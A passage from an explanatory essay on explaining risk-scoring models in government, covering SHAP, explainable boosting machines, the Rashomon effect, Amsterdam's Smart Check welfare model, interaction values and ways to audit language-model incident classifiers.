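| | Over 24 months | 20% | 8 | +1.9 |

A system with one incident and an audit 18 months ago scores 10 + 12 + 15 = 37. The official can see that it would have scored 25 without the incident and 22 with a recent audit. She can also see that, oddly, systems lose points once their last audit is more than two years old. Perhaps inspectors had stopped auditing harmless systems, so the old audits belong to the safest ones. She can ask why before anyone uses the model.

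The last column of the table contains the SHAP values. To see why, take a model with no pair terms and fill in the unknown inputs independently of the known ones. Each known input then adds its curve's height to the expected score, and each unknown one adds its curve's average. When input $i$ becomes known, its average gives way to its actual height, and nothing else changes:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$$

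The right-hand side doesn't depend on $S$, so the input adds the same amount in every order, and the average over all orders is

$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$$

For the example system, the SHAP values are +6.4 for the incident and +8.9 for the audit. They add up to 15.3, the difference between the system's score of 37 and the average of 21.7. For a model with $\sigma$, the same result holds for the total before $\sigma$ squeezes it.

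So for an additive model, SHAP loses almost nothing. If an auditor plots an input's SHAP values for a whole caseload, the points trace the input's curve, shifted up or down by a constant. But a single explanation gives only one point on each curve, so the applicant facing the three lenders couldn't tell from her attribution whether a repayment would help. She could have seen that from the lender's curve.

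Pair terms bring back some of the difficulty, because SHAP splits each term's points between two inputs. An EBM can instead chart each pair separately. Greenwell's *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package* therefore describes an EBM's explanations as exact, while those for opaque models tend to be approximate.

An exact description of the model can still be wrong about the world. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) shows that different algorithms for fitting GAMs can find different patterns in the same data. An official who sees a curve drop at 24 months should therefore check whether another algorithm finds the same drop.

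### Why a simple model might exist

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class $\mathcal F$ whose training error is within a tolerance $\theta$ of the best:

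$$R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

$\hat L$ is the error on the training data, and $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest error. If the best model is wrong on 20 percent of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on 21 percent of cases or fewer.

Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Suppose that a complicated class of models includes 500 simple ones, and that 1 percent of all models in the class are good. If the simple models were a random sample of the class, the chance that none was good would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 percent. If only one model in a thousand were good, the chance would be 61 percent.

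Simple models aren't really a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call this case artificial. They also give conditions that are more natural: every complicated model has a simple one close to it, and a small change in a model changes its error only slightly. Under these conditions, a good model surrounded by other good models has a good simple neighbour.

Large Rashomon sets are more likely when outcomes are noisy. If 30 percent of a group of welfare applications contain an error, and nothing in the files distinguishes them from the rest, no model can be right about more than 70 percent of the group, however complicated. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that analysts respond to noise by choosing simpler types of model, since complicated ones fit chance patterns in the training data. A larger share of these simpler models then performs nearly as well as the best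 one. When labels aren't noisy, as with pictures of chairs, a complicated model can keep improving. The argument therefore doesn't apply to all data, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of labels that a complicated function produces without noise.

An agency can't check the conditions directly, because they depend on how models would perform on the whole population, but it can try several very different algorithms. According to a rule of thumb in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), if boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model may succeed.

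In the random-sample theorem, "simpler" only means that a model comes from a smaller class, which doesn't guarantee that people can read it. Even if a good simple model exists, someone still has to find it, and finding the best short list of rules or scorecard can be computationally very hard.

The Rashomon effect also creates a problem for the people being scored. Two models that are each correct in 80 percent of cases can disagree on as many as 40 percent. If an agency picks the interpretable one, a person it flags can learn exactly why, but she can also point out that an equally accurate model would not have flagged her.

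### How large are the differences?

Comparisons on tabular data support Rudin on most datasets, but not all. According to INSEAD Knowledge, researchers tested models on nearly 100 datasets, and on almost 70 percent of them they could use a more explainable model without losing accuracy.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned all of them extensively, for a total of 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. An interpretable model can therefore be as accurate as an opaque one, though it may not always be.

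*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, although their advantage shrank over time.

The choice among interpretable models also matters. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were best at predicting quantities. The best method for predicting categories, such as fraud or no fraud, was harder to identify in advance, so an agency would need to try several.

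Overall accuracy can hide a difference that matters to an inspectorate. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared models on two public-policy tasks. One was to find pupils at risk of failing so that a school could tutor them, and the other was to find houses worth at least $645,000 so that tax assessors could inspect them. The school and the assessors could each handle only a quarter of the cases, so the researchers also measured how often each model was right about the quarter it ranked highest.

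| Task | Model | Overall accuracy | Right about the top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Houses | XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| | Decision tree | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Logistic regression was as good as XGBoost at choosing which pupils to tutor, but XGBoost was seven percentage points better than the best interpretable model at choosing which houses to inspect. Assessors could inspect about 5,400 of the 21,613 houses, so the difference amounts to roughly 380 more correct choices.

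The gap may be overstated, however. About a quarter of the houses were above the price limit. If XGBoost was right about 85 percent of the quarter of houses it ranked highest, then labeling that quarter "yes" and the rest "no" would classify 92.5 percent of all houses correctly, but its reported accuracy is only 89 percent. The same calculation for logistic regression gives 87.5 percent, which agrees with the reported 88. Bell and colleagues also left out EBMs. They used only linear models and decision trees as interpretable models, and Rudin says a GAM can be far more powerful than a linear model.

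Additive models do worst when the outcome depends on several inputs in combination, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. In an extreme case, suppose an AI system needs inspection if an odd number of three conditions are true, and each condition is true half the time, independently of the others. Knowing only one or two of the conditions leaves the chance that the system needs inspection at 50 percent. An EBM limited to single-input curves and pairwise terms would therefore give every system the same score, while a tree that checks all three conditions in turn would always be right. Welfare and credit data are unlikely to be this extreme, but an agency that finds boosted trees performing much better than an EBM should suspect a combination of this kind.

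The strongest opaque models have also improved. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables. It uses the known cases in a new table to predict the unknown ones, without the usual training. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, well-tuned boosted trees ranked above one such model, TabPFNv2. A year later, foundation models had taken the lead, and the developers' report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranks two versions of their own model first and second.

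These rankings use Elo ratings, which come from chess and reflect how often one method beats another. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on 51 datasets and gives TabPFN-3.5 a rating of 1,859 and the older TabPFN-2.6 a rating of 1,577, so the newer model should win about 84 percent of the time. But in the same table, the newer model's errors appear to be only about 6 percent smaller on average, like going from 20 errors per hundred cases to 19. A large difference in Elo is therefore not a good reason for an agency to give up a readable model.

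The studies that found GAMs competitive mostly compared them with older methods, so they don't show that GAMs can match the newest ones. Foundation models are also harder to inspect than boosted trees, because they have no separate formula for each task and use the past cases in every prediction. But they may help to build readable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using foundation models to choose a GAM's interaction terms.

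An agency choosing a governance model should fit an EBM and an opaque model to the same data and compare them on the decisions it will make. If it can inspect 1,000 firms, it should count how many of the 1,000 firms each model ranks highest turn out to have problems. If the opaque model finds 20 more, the agency can decide, and say publicly, whether 20 more cases justify using a model that nobody can interpret.

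### Readable to whom?

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understand interpretable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in property. Each participant saw one opaque and one interpretable system, with the inputs ranked by importance. Some of the opaque systems came with SHAP values. Participants had to predict the system's output for a pupil or house and name the most important input.

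On average, participants did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree often named the input at the top as the most important, whether or not it was. Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra information overwhelmed people.

The participants spent only about ten minutes on the survey, and the ranking of inputs already contained the answer to the second task. Some participants also misunderstood that task and looked for the input that mattered most for the particular case. An auditor has more time and asks different questions, such as why a curve drops at 24 months, and SHAP values for one case wouldn't show that drop. Still, the study gives agencies reason not to assume that caseworkers will understand a model because specialists call it interpretable.

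### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, was an EBM with 15 inputs. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city built and tested it. Caseworkers screened new welfare applications and passed suspicious ones to investigators, and Smart Check was supposed to take over the screening. It scored each application and referred those above 0.56 for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

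None of the inputs was gender, nationality or ethnic background, but the developers knew that other inputs could act as proxies. So the city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
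| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, while the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

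The figures in the table imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch ones were labelled worth investigating. When groups differ like this, improving one measure of fairness can make another worse. The difference may partly reflect how caseworkers applied the label, since the city admitted that labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been harsher on non-Dutch applicants, the model would have learned that bias, and its curves would still have looked normal.

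To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among the cases with nothing to investigate, it did the opposite. In a new test, the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the groups differed more than before in the share of their flags that were wrong, and full-time parents fared worse relative to other applicants than they had before.

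The city used the reweighted model on real applications in the summer of 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation would find something hardly changed. In late November, the city announced it was shelving the pilot.

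The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the city couldn't determine whether it discriminated. The two accounts conflict, because more investigations with the same success rate would mean more false positives. Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was no direct comparison to settle the matter.

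Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. If 7 percent was the true rate among applicants, a score of 0.56 from a model trained on an even split would correspond to a real probability of only about 9 percent. Correcting for this in an EBM changes only the constant $\beta_0$ and not the curves, so the problem isn't visible in them. Someone has to compare the training data with the real caseload to find it.

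Readability did secure a few things. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register says that Smart Check makes clear which data led to a flag, and for an EBM that is a credible claim. An EBM also makes it possible to trace a difference between groups to particular inputs. Without pair terms, the difference in average score between groups $G$ and $H$, before squeezing, is exactly

$$\sum_j\big(\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)\mid G]-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)\mid H]\big)$$

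If most of the difference came from one curve, the city could flatten or remove that curve and test the model again. But the city would need to know which group each person belongs to, and the result would be about scores, not wrongful flags.

Amsterdam's openness was separate from its model's interpretability. The city handed over its code and documentation as soon as Lighthouse Reports asked, and it ran the journalists' tests on data it couldn't legally share. Those tests counted correct and wrong flags in each group, and an auditor could run them just as well on an opaque model.

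No one could have predicted the reversal from the curves either. If the city used the same reweighted model in the test and the pilot, the curves were identical both times, so the change must have come from the applicants, the investigators' judgements or chance. The city could discover the reversal only by checking what happened to the people the model flagged.

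## What research would explain more without losing accuracy?

An agency can keep an accurate but opaque model and still learn more about it than SHAP values show. If the agency can run the model, it can often answer a specific question by changing the inputs in a case and running the model again. Newer kinds of attribution show which inputs affect the output in combination, or which ones guarantee it. Developers can also train a model to use fewer combinations of inputs, which leaves less to explain. Most tests of these methods measure whether the numbers are accurate, which doesn't establish that an official would learn anything from them.

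### Which inputs work together

The inspection models $f$ and $g$ give the same SHAP values to a system with public use and past incidents, because SHAP divides the effect of the combination between the two inputs. An interaction value reports that effect separately. For inputs $A$ and $B$, it is

$$I_{AB}=v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\emptyset)$$

Under $f$, the expected score is 32.5 if we know neither input, 50 if we know only $A$, 45 if we know only $B$, and 70 if we know both. The value of the pair is therefore 70 − 50 − 45 + 32.5 = 7.5 points under $f$, and zero under $g$, which only adds up its inputs.

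| | Under $f$ | Under $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| $A$ by itself | +17.5 | +21.25 |
| $B$ by itself | +12.5 | +16.25 |
| The pair | +7.5 | 0 |
| Score | 70 | 70 |

The operator can now work out how withdrawing the system from public use would change its score. Under $f$, the expected score is 32.5 + 12.5 = 45 when we know only that the system has had past incidents. Half the systems in the background are in public use, so 45 is halfway between 70 and the score after withdrawal, which must be 20. The same calculation for $g$ gives 27.5, so the operator can tell whether withdrawal would prevent an inspection.

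Interaction values can help answer two of the overseer's questions: what rule the model follows and what would change the result. The calculation works here because each input has only two values and the operator knows the background sample. Interaction values don't help the applicant who was choosing between three lenders, because each lender uses a single input, so there are no pairs to report.

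A pair can also have a negative value, which means the inputs overlap. Suppose a model gives 40 points to a system with public use, past incidents or both. In the same population, the average score is 30, and knowing that either input is present raises it to 40. Each input gets 10 points and the pair gets −10, because the second input adds nothing once we know the first. As *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) points out, individual Shapley values can't show whether inputs reinforce or duplicate each other.

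With three or more inputs, an analyst has to decide how large a combination to report. One option is n-Shapley values, which stop at a chosen size and still add up to the difference from the average. Suppose a model gives 80 points when three conditions are all true, and each is true half the time, independently of the others. A case that meets all three is 70 points above the average:

| | Report stops at pairs | Report includes the triple |
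|---|---|---|
| Each condition | 8.3 | 10 |
| Each pair | 15 | 10 |
| All three together | not shown | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 70 |

A reader of the first column would think pairs matter most, although the model has no rule about pairs. Interaction values still depend on the value function and the background sample, so they add a choice to the ones SHAP already requires.

The number of combinations is a bigger obstacle. Thirty inputs make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Rotterdam's 315 inputs make 49,455 pairs and more than five million triples.

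In tree-based models, many of these values are zero because two inputs can interact only if they appear on the same path through a tree. Each of Rotterdam's 500 trees has at most nine splits, so at most 36 pairs of inputs can interact in each tree, or 18,000 in total. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) notes that calculating Shapley values for neural networks is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult logic puzzle.

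For other models, the software has to estimate. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduce a method called ProxySHAP, which works as follows:

1. Choose a sample of coalitions and find the opaque model's value for each.
2. Train boosted trees, the proxy, to predict this value from which inputs are in the coalition.
3. Calculate the proxy's interaction values exactly by going through its leaves.
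4. Optionally, estimate the interactions in the proxy's errors and add them to the result.

Step 4 removes the bias from an imperfect proxy but adds noise. For combinations of up to $k$ of $n$ inputs, the sampling variance can grow in proportion to $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of sampled coalitions. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 inputs, or when the sample is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. For triples in a model with 315 inputs, the sample would need many more than 99,225 coalitions. If each coalition requires one run for each of 100 background cases, explaining the model's output for one person would take many more than ten million runs.

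They tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets, usually explaining 30 cases from each, and report lower errors than the previous best methods with both small and large samples. It also worked with more than 1,000 inputs, though for models not made of trees they could check the estimates exhaustively only up to 25 inputs. In many of the tabular tests, the model they explained was itself made of boosted trees, which may favour a proxy of the same type. They acknowledge this and say the method kept its advantage on neural networks. In a test on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, the correction in step 4 made the calculation about ten times slower without improving it.

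An accurate list of interactions may still be too hard to use. *shapiq* (2024), which presents a toolbox for computing them, warns that charts of higher-order interactions may overload people with information and lead them to misinterpret the model. *FINCH* (2025) reports a user study of a tool that shows how several inputs jointly affect a prediction. The participants were all highly experienced in machine learning, and they found the display of interaction effects the hardest part. A caseworker would presumably find it harder still. An auditor could avoid most of the problem by looking only at the few largest pairwise interactions across the whole caseload, then running the model to see what each one does.

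Better scores on technical benchmarks don't show that an explanation helps people. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that common measures of explanation quality didn't match how well people made decisions. Researchers therefore need to test whether inspectors can use interaction values to predict what the model will output for an altered case.

### Crediting the inputs that guarantee an output

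The critics who showed that SHAP can give zero credit to an input that settles the output have proposed a replacement. They keep Shapley's rule but change the value function:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the inputs in } S \text{ guarantees the output}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The resulting "corrected SHAP scores" are simple to interpret. If we fix a case's inputs one at a time, the output becomes certain at some point. An input's score is the share of all possible orders in which fixing that input makes the output certain. Marques-Silva and colleagues took the idea from Shapley and Shubik's 1954 measure of voting power, which is based on how often a voter's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

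In the critics' two-input tree, the input that determines the output now gets 1 and the other gets 0. The scores can also distinguish the two inspection models. With a threshold of 25, public use is enough for an inspection under $f$, while either public use or past incidents is enough under $g$.

| Model and input | SHAP value for the decision | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| $f$, public use | 0.5 | 1 |
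| $f$, past incidents | 0 | 0 |
| $g$, public use | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| $g$, past incidents | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The SHAP values show how unusual the decision was, but corrected scores don't, because they always add up to 1. The SHAP values are small under $g$ because $g$ would select three quarters of all systems for inspection, which leaves little to explain about why this one was selected.

For a numerical score, the analyst must also choose how close two outputs must be to count as the same. If only a score of exactly 70 counts, neither input guarantees it under $f$, both are necessary, and each gets 0.5. If the tolerance is 40 points, public use alone guarantees a score within the range and gets 1. At 50 points, past incidents alone also guarantee it, and each input gets 0.5 again. Because the results depend on this tolerance, corrected scores are easier to interpret when the model outputs a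 decision than when it outputs a numerical score. They also work when the outputs are categories with no natural order, such as types of AI harm, because the value function depends only on whether the output stays the same.

The critics' tool, nuSHAP, estimates corrected scores by trying random orders of the inputs. In the published tests, Létoffé and colleagues set it to estimate each score to within 0.0015 with 98.5 percent probability. By the usual normal approximation, this could take about 660,000 orders. The 98.5 percent figure accounts only for error from sampling the orders, not for any mistakes nuSHAP makes about which sets of inputs guarantee the output.

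An exact check is feasible for some simple types of model but can be very slow for complicated ones, so nuSHAP usually checks a sample of cases. It accepts a set of inputs as sufficient if no case in the sample has the same values for those inputs and a different output. Suppose every sampled system with past incidents happens to be in public use. Past incidents would then appear to guarantee an inspection under $f$, and the two inputs would each get 0.5 instead of 1 and 0. Finely measured inputs cause the same problem as in SHAP with matching, because a value that no other case in the sample shares appears to guarantee the output. Marques-Silva and colleagues let the user treat nearby values as equal, but the user has to decide what counts as nearby. They acknowledge that explanations from a sample are accurate about the data but not necessarily about the model.

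In the comparison of nuSHAP with SHAP, the tools took the following times per case:

| Data | Inputs | SHAP | nuSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | under 0.1 s | 1.5 s |
| Census income | 14 | 3.4 s | 1.9 s |
| Insurance customers | 85 | 28.2 s | 1.7 s |
| DNA sequences | 180 | 23.0 s | 4.5 s |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 281.3 s | 48.9 s |

These times are somewhat too favorable to nuSHAP. It reused cases that SHAP had already sampled, so its times may leave out the time spent producing them. The models for the insurance and DNA data were boosted trees, which TreeSHAP can explain much faster than the sampling version of SHAP used in the comparison. Still, a few seconds per case is fast enough for an agency that explains individual decisions.

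The same group wrote the critique, designed the replacement and ran the comparison. The group counts an explanation as misleading if it gives credit to an irrelevant input or none to a relevant one, and chose a value function that prevents both errors. The corrected scores pass that test by construction, so passing it isn't independent evidence that they help anyone. A low overlap with SHAP also doesn't show which ranking is more useful. Létoffé and colleagues leave open whether anyone can find an efficient way to compute the scores exactly, or a better way to approximate them.

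### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question instead of an explanation method. "Why is this system high-risk?" is too vague to test, but running the model once more would give an exact answer to "Would this system still score above 25 if its operator withdrew it from public use?"

Questions about a range of values take more runs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5 percent can move the output by 1 percent, and suppose the output never changes faster than the input does. The auditor tries random values within the range and looks for a change. Bilodeau and colleagues show that with $n$ runs, the chance of catching a model that is sensitive in this way is at least

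$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the change in output that matters, $\delta$ is the size of the range, and $L$ is the limit on how fast the output can change. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five runs give a 92 percent chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change at once.

The output of boosted trees changes in jumps, so no such limit $L$ exists for them. But an auditor who has the model file can do better than random testing, because changing an input between two neighbouring split points doesn't affect the output. One run in each interval is therefore enough. Rotterdam's model has at most 4,500 splits among its 315 inputs, so there are at most 4,815 intervals. With that many runs, an auditor could find exactly how one person's score would respond to any change to a single entry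 in her file. This would answer the question that the applicant with three lenders could not. Changes to two entries at once would take far more runs, so the auditor would have to choose which pairs to test.

A direct test can also help show whether a model is fair. Changing one trait for everyone, as Lighthouse Reports did with the Rotterdam data, takes only two model runs per person, or about 60,000 for all recipients. However, it doesn't detect proxies for that trait.

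Counterfactual explanations identify changes that would reverse a decision. Létoffé and colleagues describe a strict version called a contrastive explanation, which is a set of inputs, none of them unnecessary, that can reverse the decision if they change while the others stay fixed. Under $f$, public use alone is such a set. Under $g$, the operator would have to both withdraw the system from public use and have a clean record, since either change alone would leave the score above 25.

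Contrastive sets and sufficient sets determine each other. A minimal sufficient set contains at least one input from every contrastive set, and no input that isn't needed for this. The lender refused an applicant with 70 percent credit use and one late payment. Changing either input could have reversed the refusal, so each is a contrastive set. The only minimal sufficient set must then contain both, which means the lender refused her because of the combination. Algorithms can find all the contrastive sets efficiently for decision trees, but for some other types of model even finding one is hard.

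The logical definition allows an input to take any possible value, however unrealistic. A lender has to exclude changes the applicant can't make and decide which of the others would be easiest for her. She also needs to know how long the answer will hold, because the lender may have replaced its model by the time she reapplies.

When a counterfactual changes several inputs, she may want to know how much each change matters. Suppose an operator withdraws its system from public use and clears its record. Under $f$, the score falls by 60 points, from 70 to 10. The first change alone would have lowered the score by 50 points, and the second alone by 40. These add up to 90 because either change removes the 30-point bonus for the combination, so adding the separate drops counts that bonus twice.

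*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) proposes a way to divide such joint effects. It breaks each input's change into small steps and applies Shapley's rule, or a related one, to the steps. Ten steps for each of two inputs give about a million combinations, but the model's output depends only on how many steps each input has taken, so there are only 11 × 11 = 121 cases to run. The tests cover simulations, German credit data, heart disease data and handwritten digits. For smooth models, the results approach a limit as the steps get smaller, but the proof doesn't extend to trees. In a government letter, listing the three separate drops of 50, 40 and 60 points may be more useful than dividing them by any method.

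Attributions can also come with error bars, so that an official could see when not to trust a ranking. *Verified SHAP* (2026) develops bounds on the exact Shapley values of neural networks. If the bounds for public use were 19 to 23 points and those for past incidents were 14 to 18, the official could be sure that public use ranked first for that model and background sample. If the bounds overlapped, she could report a tie.

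Such bounds don't cover the choice of background sample, which can matter more. Suppose half of all systems are in public use and an agency draws a background sample of 100. The sample will usually contain between 40 and 60 systems in public use. Suppose also that half of the sampled systems have past incidents, independently of public use. Public use will then contribute 25.5 points if the sample has 40 systems in public use and 17 points if it has 60. An exact algorithm would return either number without any sign of uncertainty. An agency can detect this error by repeating the calculation with several background samples, which takes more computing time but no new method.

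### Training a model to be easier to explain

Developers can also change the model itself, while trying to keep its accuracy. The usual approach is to add a penalty to the error that training minimises:

$$\text{error}+\lambda\times\text{penalty}$$

The penalty might be the strength of the interactions, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. With $\lambda=0$, the developer gets the ordinary model.

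The inspection score shows how this can reduce accuracy. Let $c$ be the strength of the interaction between public use and past incidents, which is 7.5 points in $f$. Suppose the four kinds of system are equally common, the error is the average squared difference from $f$, and the penalty is $c^2$. Training then shrinks the interaction to $7.5/(1+\lambda)$ and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

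| $\lambda$ | Interaction | Variation in $f$ explained | Score with past incidents only | Decisions that match $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 100% | 20 | All |
| 1 | 3.75 | 97% | 23.75 | All |
| 2 | 2.5 | 95% | 25 | Three in four |
| Very large | 0 | 89% | 27.5 | Three in four |

At $\lambda=1$, the interaction is half as strong and no decisions change. At $\lambda=2$, the model still explains 95 percent of the variation, but the agency would now inspect systems that have past incidents and no public use, which make up a quarter of the total. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy on the agency's decisions, not only on the scores, before and after weakening the interaction.

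A developer can also forbid certain structures. XGBoost has settings that prevent chosen inputs from appearing together on a path, so an agency could allow interactions only between inputs it has a reason to combine. Other XGBoost settings require the score to move in only one direction as an input rises. A lender could use these to guarantee that lower credit use never reduces an applicant's score. None of the three lenders' curves would satisfy this rule, because each dips between 60 and 80 percent. With the rule in place, the applicant would know that a repayment couldn't lower her score, which no attribution could have shown her, though she still wouldn't know whether it would raise it.

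Removing inputs that duplicate others is simpler, and it didn't reduce accuracy in Han's broadband model. But boosted trees can learn an interaction between income and education without a separate input for it, so Han's retrained model may still use that interaction even though the ranking doesn't show it.

Penalising attributions is riskier than limiting the model's structure. If a developer penalises the SHAP value of gender, training might reduce the model's use of gender, or it might produce a model in which gender's positive and negative effects cancel out, as the first input's do in the critics' tree. With a structural limit, an auditor can confirm from the model file that two inputs never share a path.

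### Language models that classify incidents

A language model that rates an incident report has no fixed list of named inputs, but an analyst can treat the words as inputs, hide some of them and see how the model's output changes. Interactions between words matter a great deal in text. Suppose a model gives a severity of 1 to a report that says no one was injured. Hiding "no one" raises the severity to 4. Hiding "injured" leaves it at 1, whether or not "no one" is hidden too. SHAP gives "injured" +1.5 and "no one" −1.5, as if "no one" made any report less severe. Interaction values give "injured" +3, "no one" 0 and the pair −3, which shows that "no one" matters only because of what it negates.

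Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) developed *ProxySPEX* to find such combinations in long texts. Like ProxySHAP, it trains boosted trees to imitate the model's response when parts of the input are hidden, then extracts the interactions from the trees. In 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, they observed that when a large combination mattered, the smaller combinations within it usually mattered too. The method relies on this pattern, which is of a kind that boosted trees are good at finding.

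The ProxySPEX paper tested the method on film reviews of 256 to 512 words, two question-answering tasks and a set of captioned images. It measured faithfulness by how well an explanation predicted the model's output when other random sets of words were hidden. ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 percent more faithful than LASSO, which gives each word a separate weight. The paper also cites earlier work in which SHAP predicted such outputs worse than a constant guess. That test is harsh for SHAP, which divides up one output and doesn't try to predict thousands of others, but it shows how much separate word scores can leave out.

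These explanations take many runs of the model. For a text with $n$ words, Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs, which is about 7,000 to 28,000 for a 400-word report. Explaining all 1,600 incidents in the AI Incident Tracker at the higher rate would take about 44 million runs. An analyst can greatly reduce the number by hiding whole sentences instead of single words, as Butler and colleagues did in one of their question-answering tasks. A report of 20 sentences would then need at most about 700 runs. Thies and colleagues report lower errors than ProxySPEX for the same number of runs, so the number needed may fall further.

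The explanation also needed about 200 terms to reach its full faithfulness, far too many for an official to read. Hiding words produces texts that nobody would write, so the model's response to them may be poor evidence of how it processes normal reports. The method needs a numerical output, such as the model's confidence in a label, but an agency that rents a model may see only the label. The tests used language models much smaller than those that now classify incidents.

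The tracker's design allows an option that takes less computation. In the version Mylius describes, the tracker rates severity from a list of harms alone, so an auditor could delete harms from the list and repeat only that step. With six harms, there are 64 possible lists, so 64 runs would give exact Shapley values and every interaction, for all ten severity categories at once. A shorter list of harms is also a natural input, unlike a sentence with words missing. The result would show which harms raised the rating, but not whether the list was correct. If the model's ratings vary from run to run, the auditor would have to repeat each run and average the results.

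Researchers can also apply attribution to the internal components of a language model. Butler and colleagues applied their method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose internal workings are open to inspection. An attention head passes information from one part of a text to another. The researchers switched off combinations of heads while the model answered multiple-choice questions, and found that interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers. Knowing these interactions let them remove more heads than LASSO did. This identifies which heads the model needs for a task, but not what those heads do or why one report got a high rating. Butler and colleagues describe attribution as a complement to work on how a model computes its answers.

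To explain a rating, a researcher would need to find an internal pattern that corresponds to something meaningful, such as the presence of a child among the victims. The researcher would then have to alter the pattern and check whether the rating changes, because a model can represent a fact that has no influence on its answer. An agency can do this only if it has access to the model's internals.

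The easiest explanation to get from a language model is its own, such as the justifications the tracker stores, but a justification can be plausible even if something other than its stated reasons determined the rating.

An auditor can test stated reasons by editing the report. If the justification cites three injuries, the auditor can change the report so that nobody was hurt and see whether the rating falls. She can also change something that should be irrelevant, such as the company's name. If the rating changes and neither justification mentions the company, the stated reasons left out something that affected the rating. She should also run the unedited reports twice to find out how often the rating changes by chance.

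A rating that stays the same is harder to interpret. Under the inspection model $g$, a system in public use with past incidents stays above the threshold if only one of those facts changes, because either is enough for an inspection. Similarly, a report might mention three injuries and a large data leak, either of which would justify a high severity rating. Removing only the injuries wouldn't lower the rating, but the model may still have been right to cite them. The auditor would have to remove the leak as well before concluding that the injuries made no difference.
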